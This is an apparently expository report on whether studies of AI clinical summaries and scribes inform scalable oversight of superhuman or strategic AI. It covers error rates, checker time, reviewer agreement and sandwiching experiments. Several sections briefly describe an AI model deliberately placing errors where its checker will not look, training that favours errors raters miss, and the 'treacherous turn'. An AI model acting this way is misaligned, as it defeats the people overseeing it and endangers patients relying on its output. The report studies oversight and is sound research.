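# How far clinical summarization informs oversight of superhuman or strategic AI

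## Two kinds of oversight and the argument that connects them

Clinical summarization condenses a patient's medical record into a text short enough to read before treating the patient. Doctors have long done this for one another, and hospitals now use language models for it too. Clinicians often act on the summary without going back to the record. AI safety researchers study a similar problem called scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot readily judge unaided. Hospitals already face their version of the problem with real patients, so their experience may offer early lessons for scalable oversight. How much it can teach depends largely on two features of the clinic. The full record exists, so somebody could check a summary against it, and the software's errors are not designed to get past the person checking.

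### Charts and summaries

A chart is the full record of a patient's care, including notes, test results, orders and medication lists. Charts have grown much longer since hospitals moved to electronic records. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes on file at 730,968 emergency department visits in one American health system. The median patient had 5 notes and 1,735 words on file in 2006, and 359 notes and 58,662 words by 2022, when nearly one patient in five had a chart longer than *Moby Dick*. These counts exclude laboratory and radiology reports, and everything from other health systems. At 250 words a minute, the median 2022 chart would take almost four hours to read. An emergency physician who sees three new patients an hour has twenty minutes for each, and the interview, examination, tests and treatment leave a few minutes at most for the chart.

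A clinical summarizer is a language model that condenses a chart or a consultation into a shorter text for clinicians. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Epic Systems, a large vendor of record software, built into its product. Ten physicians in San Diego tried it in 2024. The tool sent a selection of the patient's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4, with one fixed prompt for all specialties, and returned a summary. Input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is about a twelfth of the median chart length that Patterson and colleagues found, though newer models accept far more.

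Other designs are more structured. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had a model first extract the items on a heart failure checklist from a patient's notes, then write up the extracts as prose, with references to the notes at the bottom. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of physicians who said they used AI to generate chart summaries rose from 8% in 2023 to 12% in 2024 (*2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*) and 28% in 2026 (*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*).

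A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong about the patient. It can fail through hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support, or omissions, which leave out important content from the source. The San Diego physicians complained of missing information 46 times and of hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times.

In an invented case, a man of 74 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, had taken the blood thinner apixaban for six years. In March he bled from the stomach. The hospital team stopped the drug, and in the discharge note they explained why and asked his other doctors not to restart it. In October he fell at home and went to an emergency department. The summarizer worked from the March note and forty older ones, nearly all of which mentioned apixaban, and its summary included the line "Atrial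 fibrillation, on apixaban 5 mg twice daily."

The physician sees a fluent sentence that includes a dose and fits the diagnosis. It looks just like the nineteen true sentences around it. If she believes it, she may give a drug to reverse a blood thinner that is not in the patient's body, or the ward team may order apixaban for the night and cause a second bleed.

The physician could check that line in perhaps a minute by opening the current medication list, seeing no apixaban, and searching the notes for the name. But she would have to suspect that line already. If she doesn't know which of the twenty sentences is wrong, she has to check them all, which uses up the twenty minutes she has for the patient. If one sentence in a hundred is wrong, she spends an average of a hundred minutes, the time she has for five patients, on each error she finds. An omission would take even longer to find.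 If the summary had left out the bleed, she would have no line to look up and would have to read the chart to discover that something was missing. Kahl and colleagues also judge missing information harder to detect than hallucinations.

So readers have a good reason not to compare a summary with its source: a thorough comparison takes the time that the summary saved, and it usually finds nothing wrong. The results of a small laboratory study by Verma and colleagues fit this. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure, sometimes from the chart alone and sometimes with a summary as well. When they had both, they relied only on the summary for 69.5% of the questions. They were not obviously wrong to do so, since 88.0% of their answers from the summary were correct, against 86.4% from the chart. The study does not show how often doctors on a busy ward open the chart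 behind a summary.

Doctors do check when checking takes little effort. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a study of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, most of the general practitioners said that they had to review and adjust nearly every summary. The most likely explanation is that they had been in the room a few minutes earlier and could easily check the summary against their own memory.

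Official policy still relies on the clinician's check. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on such software, found that the documents agreed most clearly on verification by the clinician. Manitoba's medical regulator, for example, requires doctors to "verify and validate" generated content before it enters the record. Kahl and colleagues note that a physician who acts on an erroneous chart summary would be liable for it.

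### Oversight of superhuman and strategic systems

In AI safety, scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI on work they cannot easily judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The supervision can consist of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to stay effective after the models reach human level.

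The phrase "scalable oversight" has also reached medicine, with a shifted meaning. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) discuss an AI coaching tool that patients use between therapy sessions. They argue that having a clinician review every output fails at scale and may even reduce safety. Three of the five authors work for the company that deployed the tool. The difficulty they describe is volume, since a therapist could presumably judge any one of the 350,000 conversations in an hour. In the AI-safety sense, the difficulty would remain even if a reviewer had a month to judge a single output.

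Bowman and colleagues mention that such methods must work both when models have important knowledge or abilities that people lack and when models are "acting intentionally to mislead us". These are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse because the most worrying imagined systems have both.

A task is superhuman when the AI performs it better than the best people available to check it. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero is a clear example. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that top players probably could not reliably recognize AlphaGo Zero's moves as good. But the program plays to win, not to influence whoever checks its moves, and the result of the game gives a precise signal of whether it played well.

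A strategic error is a wrong or misleading output that a system produces because of what it expects its checker to notice or do. Even a weak system can make one. For example, a model that summarizes worse than any junior doctor but has worked out that its reviewer reads only the first paragraph might put its guesses further down, where anyone who kept reading would catch them.

Training can select for a third kind of error, between the honest slip and the strategic error. Developers often train models on people's approval of their outputs. If raters approve of confident summaries and overlook the mistakes in them, training will favour confident summaries with overlooked mistakes. The errors that remain are then the ones that checkers tend to miss, even if the model has no intention to mislead anyone.

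Cotra calls a task fuzzy if no simple algorithm can supply an adequate training signal for it, and gives summarization as an example. This report uses the term for tasks without clear criteria of success, on which competent judges may disagree. A clinical summary is only partly fuzzy. Two good physicians may disagree about whether it should mention an old migraine, but they will not disagree about whether the March team stopped the apixaban.

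### The argument and its uses

The argument from the clinic to stronger AI runs as follows.

1. Clinicians approve AI summaries that they have not checked against the chart, and so they miss errors.
2. People who oversee superhuman AI will approve work that they cannot check.
3. The causes of the clinicians' misses will also affect those overseers.
4. Therefore findings about clinicians and summaries inform the oversight of superhuman AI.

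Only the first premise can be measured today. The claim about future overseers is a forecast, and it is false for some superhuman work, such as Go, where people can check who won. The claim is also about people who cannot check the work, whereas the first premise is about people who have not checked it. Both groups approve unverified work, but an extra hour would help a clinician who had not looked at the evidence and might not help an overseer who had no evidence to look at.

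The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about shared causes. Clinicians may miss errors because they have no time, because the text is fluent and plausible, because looking things up is tedious, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Some of these causes could affect anyone who supervises an AI, though tedious searching can only affect people who have something to search. The argument so far covers only superhuman AI. Extending it to strategic AI requires the further premise that people miss errors for the same reasons when the system has chosen errors it predicts they will miss.

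"Inform" can also mean several things. People could use the clinical findings to warn of a problem, estimate its size or suggest remedies, and these uses need different amounts of evidence.

The most natural use of clinical summarization is as a warning that if checking fails when a trained physician has the record a click away, it will surely fail with superhuman or strategic AI. This argument from an easier case to a harder one works only if the clinic is easier in every respect that matters. If the clinic is harder in even one of them, that difficulty might be what causes the failures, and we could not infer anything about overseers who don't face it.

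Oversight may be harder in the clinic in some ways. The checkers are very rushed, and an emergency physician has to fit reviewing software around treating patients. By contrast, a company with one important output from a superhuman system could give ten specialists a month to check it.

Help with checking is scarce too. The summaries Verma and colleagues tested had references at the bottom of the page, and physicians asked for a way to see them without scrolling down each time. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* describes a better design, in which clicking any sentence opens its source in context. The evidence for it so far is a formative usability test with clinicians, who liked it. AI developers could go much further and train other models to assist the checkers. But they might not, and a company that has to approve thousands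 of outputs a day could end up with checkers as rushed as emergency physicians.

In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) use "oversight asymmetry" to describe the condition of a reviewer who must verify and correct an AI's output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so. They developed the idea from 64 Reddit threads, mainly among nurses and other health workers, and only a handful dealt directly with AI documentation. They therefore propose how oversight breaks down but don't measure how often it does. The idea is useful here because it applies to a particular reviewer with a particular duty. The same check may be manageable for one person and hopeless for another, and a hospital can put a reviewer in the second position even with an honest, ordinary summarizer.

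Trouble checking clinical summaries would be a warning about overseeing superhuman or strategic AI, but even very good checking by clinicians would offer little reassurance, because overseeing such AI is harder.

Using clinical results to estimate how often oversight will fail is much harder to justify. It assumes that if physicians miss some fraction of errors in summaries, overseers of stronger AI will miss a similar fraction. But such fractions vary widely even within one study. In Verma and colleagues' study, the same eight physicians, using the same software on the same patients, relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of the questions about a patient's dry weight (the weight without excess fluid) and for 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs. A rate that varies this much between two questions about heart failure does not predict how people will supervise,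 for example, an AI that designs experiments.

Clinical summarization can suggest remedies for overseeing superhuman or strategic AI even if it is not the easier case and does not yield the right numbers. A remedy can carry over only if the mechanism it works through is still present. For instance, linking a sentence to the note behind it can help only where there is a note.

### When a lesson carries over

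Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the usual form of this type of argument: a source domain (here the hospital) resembles a target domain (the oversight of stronger AI) in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target domain plausibly has that feature too.

Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences is not a sound way to grade such an argument, because a similarity can be real but irrelevant to the conclusion. Bartha repeats an example that compares swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments, because both relations are reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of one colour are commonly found in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments are too.

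Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that causes should decide whether an analogy is acceptable. The feature being carried over must be causally connected, in the source domain, to the known similarities, and the known differences must not include properties or causes essential to that domain. Physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with fluid flow. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed Hesse's second condition, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

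Bartha thinks this is on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning shared a dozen properties with the electricity in his laboratory, though he knew of no cause linking those properties to the attraction. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion. Bartha's own theory still requires a clear connection in the source domain between the known similarities and the feature in question, and no critical difference that would stop the same kind of connection from holding in the target domain.

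A lesson from the clinic carries over to the oversight of superhuman or strategic AI if the mechanism behind it does not depend on a feature that differs between the two settings. The physician may have believed the line about apixaban because it was fluent and fitted the diagnosis, and readers treat plausible statements as true. This mechanism does not depend on the chart, so it would work just as well on a reader without one, and the lesson that readers miss plausible errors should carry over to superhuman work. She may instead have believed the line because she had only three minutes. That depends on how the hospital staffs its emergency department, so the lesson carries over only to overseers who are equally rushed.

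The test is only as good as our knowledge of the mechanisms involved, which is a real weakness because an experiment can show that physicians missed an error without showing whether they missed it because they were rushed or because it looked convincing. Passing the test also supports only a fairly modest conclusion. Bartha distinguishes two senses of "plausible": having some degree of probability, and being worth investigating. Without direct tests on stronger systems, clinical lessons that pass are mostly plausible in the second sense.

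The clinic differs, or may differ, from the cases that concern AI-safety researchers in four ways. The most important is the reference, or ground truth, which is whatever people can compare an output with to decide whether it is right. For a chart summary, the reference is the chart. Some superhuman work also has a reference, though sometimes one that few checkers would have time to consult, such as the text of a long novel that a model has summarized. Other superhuman work may have none.

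Nothing suggests that clinical summarizers make strategic errors. In the invented case, forty notes that mention apixaban outweighed the one note that recorded stopping it, and the summarizer would have produced the same line even for a reader who checked everything.

The gap in ability between the AI and clinicians is small, too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records, and the AI's summary got the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. Given enough time, a physician could write the summary herself, and she would recognize a good one. A Go professional can't play at AlphaGo Zero's level and might not recognize its good moves.

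Finally, clinicians get feedback afterwards. The patient tells a nurse that he gave up those tablets in March, or a pharmacist queries the order, or he bleeds again. Hospitals may still fail to collect this feedback. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a Belgian university hospital piloted with 28 physicians and then opened to all staff. Although 1,028 people took it up, the volume of feedback fell compared with the pilot. But a hospital that wanted the information could collect it. With a superhuman system's plan for ten years of research, evidence of a mistake might take ten years to arrive, which is too late to be useful if the mistake is bad enough.

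### Sandwiching

Using checkable tasks to study uncheckable ones is an established idea in AI safety. In 2021, Cotra proposed a version called sandwiching. Researchers choose a fuzzy task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get the model to perform as well as the more capable group could have made it perform. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code must then find their own process for getting equally good results. In another, people who know English but barely any French oversee a translator.

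Bowman and colleagues turned this proposal into an experimental design involving expert evaluators, the model, and non-expert participants who understand the task but lack some crucial knowledge or skill. In an inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question, prompt or train it, but they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then examine what the model does and compare it with a model they have carefully supervised themselves. An outer loop repeats the exercise with revised methods and ends with a judgment on whether methods of that type suffice, how often they fail, and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The goal is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because there will be no experts to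 check a truly superhuman system.

For their own trial, they relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it or look inside it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes, so they had to depend on the model to find what they needed. Their position was close to the emergency physician's, in that the text existed and an ordinary reader could understand it, but there was no time to read it.

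A hospital that uses a summarizer fits the sandwiching setup fairly well, although nobody designed it to. The hurried physician is the non-expert, the summarizer is the model, and the same physician with the whole chart and enough time to read it is the expert. But participants in a sandwiching experiment know they cannot consult the experts, so the experiment tests how well they can find some other basis for confidence. Clinical studies mostly show what people do when a check is available but takes time, since physicians can consult the chart and often choose not to.

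Neither was designed with strategic error in mind. Cotra discusses the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves helpfully for as long as it believes it is in training and does harm afterwards, and concedes that the proposed projects are weak in not specifically aiming to bring out such behaviour. She hopes that milder forms will appear first in models too weak to do much damage, where researchers can study them. Bowman and colleagues come a little closer to addressing strategic error. Some of the oversight methods they would test, such as debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge, push the model to make the best case for a wrong answer. However, the rules of the debate assign the model that answer, so the model does not arrive at it by working out what the judge will overlook.

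## What a patient's chart can and cannot settle

Using clinical summarization as a checkable substitute for work that can't be checked assumes that a physician with the whole chart and enough time could decide whether a summary is right. But "right" can mean that the summary is faithful to the chart, that it is true of the patient, or that it contains what matters to its reader.

Given enough time, a reader can use the chart to check almost completely whether a summary is faithful to it, but only partly whether the summary is true, and hardly at all whether it includes what matters. Suppose the man in the invented case had found an old box of apixaban at home in September and started taking it again without telling anyone. A summary stating that he was off the drug would be faithful to his chart but false. A summary that listed his vaccinations correctly but left out the stomach bleed would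 be faithful and true, but nearly useless to the emergency physician.

### Faithfulness

Raters check a summary's faithfulness by comparing it with the patient's full record, which usually settles the question. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary said that a doctor had decided to raise the dose of a diabetes drug "due to worsening control". A rater found in the record that the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. The blood test that could have shown worsening had not yet been done. The rater could call this a hallucination without forming an opinion about diabetes treatment.

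Clinicians mostly agree on such comparisons. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians separately labeled 300 sentences from hospital notes according to whether a summary of the stay stated the content, reflected it indirectly or had nothing to do with it. They chose the same label for 81.0% of the sentences. Of their 57 disagreements, 33 were about whether a sentence was indirectly related or unrelated, a distinction that is hard to draw but not usually dangerous to get wrong.

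The main complication is that a chart contains many entries that can contradict each other. In the invented case, a checker who stopped at the first note mentioning apixaban would accept the false line. A summary therefore has to be faithful to the whole chart, with later entries overriding earlier ones where they conflict. Someone who reads the whole chart can usually tell which entry is current.

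### Truth about the patient

Some parts of a chart come from instruments or transactions, such as laboratory results and the log of drugs nurses have given. A reader can use these to catch mistakes in the parts that exist only because somebody typed them.

In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer checked 173 notes written in 2022 by trainee doctors in an American intensive care unit. The reviewer compared the passages that people had copied into each note with orders, results, radiology reports and medication logs, and found 521 errors across 86% of the notes. One note said the team was "holding quetiapine", an antipsychotic, while the log showed that the patient was still receiving it. The study does not show that typed text is more accurate, because the reviewer checked only copied text.

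Other errors can't be detected from the chart alone. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, sent observers to follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits. The physicians believed the study was about how they spent their time. In their notes, they recorded asking about symptoms in 1,961 body systems, and audio recordings confirmed 755 of these, or 38.5%. For physical examinations, observers confirmed 53.2% of the systems recorded in the notes. The symptom figure comes from a strict count, which treats the stock phrase "all other systems negative" as a claim to have asked about all fourteen systems. Without that phrase, the figure rises to 54.2%.

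Most of the unconfirmed entries were for parts of the body where they were unlikely to matter. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers failed to confirm only 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Still, someone reading the chart afterwards could not tell which entries were unconfirmed, because an ear examination that never happened and one that found nothing produce the same line of text.

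Recordings of other encounters gave similar results. *Lost in transcription* compared case notes with recordings of 135 encounters on surgical ward rounds. Of the 1,230 major points discussed, the notes left out 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. On one round, the team discussed 100 mL from a stomach tube and 20 mL from an abdominal drain, but the note recorded 600 mL and 280 mL. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* used 49 recorded visits to clinics for American veterans and found that nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that reviewers could not verify.

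These findings are awkward for anyone who evaluates AI notes, because the standard method is to score them against a clinician's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 such reference notes against the consultation transcripts. The notes came from two public collections, one of British consultations with actors as patients and one of simulated American encounters. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy with their transcript, with a mean of 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one.

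The audit found 1,030 discrepancies of all severities in the British notes and graded 345 of them as critical. Of the total, 56% were facts from the consultation that the note left out. Others were errors, or guesses recorded as certain, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The standard was strict, since a good note is allowed to be short, and the authors sell tools for evaluating AI notes, so they have some interest in finding fault with the free alternative. But even if most of the omissions were reasonable, a scribe that recorded everything correctly would lose marks for correct details when scored against these references.

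Patients can check some things in their charts that nobody else can. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients of three American health systems. Of 22,889 who had read their notes, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 42.3% of those called it somewhat or very serious. One patient had been sober for six years but was still recorded as a social drinker. Another found that the dose for an infusion was wrong by a factor of ten. In *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, a survey in four northern European countries, 47.9% reported errors. These are errors as patients perceived them, and patients who had found one may have been more likely to respond. Still, the surveys show that the patient is the best reference for a good part of the chart, though the patient may be asleep,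 confused or dead when someone needs to check it.

### AI-written notes in the chart

When forty notes list apixaban among a man's drugs, the strength of the evidence that he takes it depends on where the notes came from. Suppose one note in ten is wrong about a given drug. If two doctors each asked the patient and made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong about one time in a hundred. If the second doctor instead copied the first doctor's note, both would be wrong one time in ten, because the second note adds no evidence.

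Pasting is common. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million notes from one American health system in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* and found that 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. A different author had written 45.9% of the duplicated text, though shared templates may account for some of that. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copies of an error can spread through a record until nobody can correct them all. The forty apixaban notes could therefore be one entry and thirty-nine copies.

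AI scribes now draft notes of consultations, which enter the patient's chart once clinicians sign them. To find out what these products get wrong, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of those, with a third model breaking ties, and 618 survived. At least one of these verified errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

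Some errors were bad. Two products reported physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. When a patient's name was inaudible, another note gave it as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. The products had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

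Doctors put errors into charts too. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), reviewers of 100 hospital stays found an average of 1.82 errors in the physicians' narratives and 2.91 in the AI's. But with AI, the same kind of system may write the note and later summarize it. Suppose an AI mistakenly includes nifedipine in a note and a busy doctor signs it. The next summary includes nifedipine, and a careful physician checks the chart and finds it there. The summary is faithful to the chart, but the check misses the mistake because it only compares the AI's output with older AI output.

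Copying may also be harder to recognize in AI text. Steinkamp and colleagues found duplicates by looking for identical runs of ten words. That search would miss an old note that a model had reworded, and a human reader could mistake the new version for a second opinion.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) tested how AI-written text in a chart affects the next AI that reads it. The researchers used records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database that predates language models, so the original notes contained no AI text. One model, the generator, altered the records. Another, the reader, then wrote the hospital-stay section of a discharge summary. Because the researchers had each record with and without the alteration, they could attribute differences in the reader's output to the alteration.

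Their first experiment dealt with note bloat, the build-up of redundant text. The generator summarized the preceding notes, and the researchers inserted these summaries until they made up between 5% and 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of copied human text or template filler at the same positions. Another model rated the accuracy of the reader's output on a five-point scale. At 50%, AI summaries lowered accuracy by 0.47 points relative to copied text and 0.43 relative to filler. These effects are modest, about half of the variation between one run and the next. But the direction was consistent, in that all seven reader models scored worse on word overlap with the real discharge summary when the record contained AI summaries.

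The harm came from what the AI summaries contained, not from how they were worded. As a test, the generator also rewrote the copied human notes in its own words while keeping their content, and the reader did just as well with those as with the originals. The study does not establish which feature of the content was responsible.

The second experiment tested diagnostic overcall, where a note lists a possible diagnosis that the evidence does not support. The researchers give the example of a doctor who mentions a cancer's return only because the patient keeps asking, and calls it unlikely, and an AI that takes this to mean the doctor is considering it. They had the generator rephrase a passage neutrally, then made a second version with one hedged, unsupported diagnosis added. They counted the overcall as propagated if the reader's summary mentioned that diagnosis only when it was in the record.

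For the main reader, this happened in 24.6% of cases when the added diagnosis commonly accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it does not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rates for five other readers ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for diagnoses that commonly accompany the main illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that do not. The readers nearly always kept the hedge, and turned a possibility into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

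A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automated scoring on 22. But he accepted only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses as genuine overcalls, so the headline rates include some diagnoses that a doctor might reasonably have considered. Seven of the 14 propagated, and he thought 5 of those were likely to cause unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. These numbers are very small and come from artificial notes and a single round of rewriting. Nobody has yet measured how much this happens in a working hospital, where doctors correct some of the AI's notes before signing them and the rewriting continues for years.

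### What matters

A chart does not mark which facts its next reader will need. Kahl and colleagues collected comments from physicians who wanted different things from a summary. One, reading about a patient's colonoscopy, complained that the summary listed her bunions and chicken pox. Another wanted to know that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, which was in the notes but not in the summary. Kahl and colleagues suspect that using the same prompt for emergency and primary care doctors caused some of the omissions.

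A longer summary omits less but wastes more of the reader's time. In the comparison on simulated primary care records, raters agreed that clinicians' summaries had no superfluous information in 91.9% of ratings, compared with 40.5% for the AI's. But they rated the AI's summaries better at not omitting important information, and accuracy was similar. Although the raters had the full record, they could not use it to determine whether the extra sentences were worth reading.

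Researchers usually measure agreement on such judgements with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. Two judges who each reject almost everything will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. Kappa compares their observed agreement with the agreement expected if each judge kept the same overall rate of yes and no but gave the answers out by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

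It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In a study by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians judged whether 250 sentences that an AI model had flagged as possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries were clinically meaningful omissions. They agreed on 73.6% of the sentences, but one counted 59 as meaningful omissions and the other 41, and at those rates they would agree on about 67.7% by chance. Kappa is (0.736 − 0.677) / (1 − 0.677), or 0.18. Of the 83 sentences that at least one clinician counted as meaningful omissions, both counted only 17. On another 250 sentences, flagged by a model trained on doctors' past summaries, kappa was 0.43. It was 0.647 when the task was to say whether content was in a summary, but the comparison is rough because that kappa was calculated with partial credit for near misses on a three-step scale.

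These clinicians could read every note from the hospital stay, so lack of access to the notes does not explain their disagreement. However, they had never met the patients, and the patients' own doctors might have agreed more.

Fox and colleagues found the same trouble with AI graders. When two models graded the importance of the same details without guidance, their agreement reached a kappa of only 0.177. The researchers then wrote a rubric in which a fact was critical if getting it wrong would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if an error would degrade the record without changing what happened next, and peripheral if an error had no plausible consequence. Two graders using the rubric reached a kappa of 0.662.

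The rubric probably explains much of that improvement, but not necessarily all of it, because the graders also differed. Those without the rubric were successive versions of one company's model and graded 171 details, while those with it came from different companies and graded 683. An outside clinician later applied the rubric to 12 of the scribes' errors without seeing the existing grades, and matched 9 exactly and was one grade off on the other 3. *CARE* (2026), which puts calibrated warning flags on medical summaries, also relies on a written scale of importance.

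A rubric replaces a vague question, such as "Is this important?", with a narrower one that graders can answer more consistently, such as "Would this change what a clinician does?" But kappa measures agreement, and two graders can follow the same rubric to the same wrong answer. Someone also had to decide that a change in clinical action was the right test. A palliative care team might give more weight to a patient's wish to die at home than to a drug interaction, and the chart could not show that they were wrong.

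The share of proposed errors upheld on review depended heavily on the standard applied. Fox and colleagues reran part of their census of scribes, giving 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, to the stricter of the two reviewing models under two instructions. The model upheld 9.3% when told to refute an error whenever that was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The notes and transcripts were the same both times, and the errors upheld under the lenient instruction included all those upheld under the strict one.

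The share of notes with at least one upheld error was 27.8% under the strict instruction and 96.5% under the lenient one. The figure of "one note in three" therefore applies only to these three scribes under the strict standard, and "nearly every note" would have been an equally honest headline under the lenient one. Two clinicians reviewed 13 errors that the strict process had rejected despite rating them important, and considered all 13 genuine. This suggests that the strict count is low, but the evidence is weak because the clinicians also accepted nearly everything else they saw.

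Some kinds of error depended on the standard more than others. In the full census, the strict process upheld 32.2% of alleged errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of alleged fabrications, compared with 6.1% of alleged omissions. A reviewer can check the first two kinds by looking for the number or statement in the transcript. In the rerun, replacing the strict process with the lenient instruction raised the share of allegations upheld for text under the wrong heading from 4.3% to 88.5%. Everyone could see where the text was, but reviewers had to decide whether its placement counted as an error.

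Both studies by Fox and colleagues compare notes with the transcript of one conversation, not a whole chart, so their error rates are a poor guide to chart summaries. A transcript is short and has few outdated entries, so it rarely poses problems like finding one stopped drug among forty old notes. It also records what people said, but not what the doctor felt when examining the patient or whether the patient was telling the truth. The effect of the instruction should carry over better, because it comes from the reviewer's standard, and a longer source would only add items to argue about. That is an inference, though Lin and colleagues' two clinicians had all the notes from a hospital stay and still disagreed, which supports it.

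### The unverifiable part

Even with unlimited time, a checker reading the chart may be unable to verify a fact in a clinical summary that only one note recorded, such as what a patient said about chest pain in an unrecorded conversation. There was a right answer, and someone can often still recover it by asking the patient or repeating the examination. AI-written notes will make such facts harder to spot, because one mistaken entry may be repeated in different wordings, but more evidence would still settle them.

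The chart also cannot settle how important a piece of information is, except in obvious cases. More evidence may not help here, since clinicians with the same notes can still disagree about what a summary needed to include. This part of clinical summarization is unverifiable in the stronger sense, and it resembles the fuzzy tasks that worry AI safety researchers. It is probably a small part, because most sentences in a summary concern drugs, results and events, and some omissions are obvious to everyone. In 24 of the 25 summaries that Lin and colleagues tested, both clinicians confirmed at least one of the same missing items. Nobody has measured how many omissions fall between those items and trivial ones like the bunions.

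In any study of clinicians who check AI summaries, the chart can show that they overlooked a wrong dose. But if they accept a summary that lacks an item on the researchers' list, they may have missed the omission, or they may have read the same chart and decided the item did not belong.

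## Superhuman work with and without something to check against

A physician who checks a summary has two advantages. She has a chart to compare it with, and she could have written the summary herself. These advantages are separate, so an AI that becomes more capable than its checkers does not necessarily remove both. Nobody can find the prime factors of a 200-digit number by hand, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. There can also be nothing to check against when the AI is not superhuman. A mediocre chatbot's advice on whether to forgive a brother is no better than a friend's, yet nothing exists that would show whether it was right.

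Some tasks have a cheap check that settles the matter. Others have a reference that takes a long time to consult, or one that arrives only after somebody has acted on the work. For the rest, no adequate reference exists. All of these situations can occur whether or not the AI is better than its checkers:

| What the checker has | AI no better than its checkers | AI better than its checkers |
|---|---|---|
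| A cheap, decisive check | A completed sudoku | A machine-checked proof of a famous conjecture |
| A reference that is slow to consult | A summary of a patient's chart | A summary of every paper in a field |
| A reference that arrives later | A guess about tomorrow's rain | A plan for ten years of research |
| No adequate reference | Advice on forgiving a brother | An assessment that a new AI is safe |

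### Proofs that a machine can check

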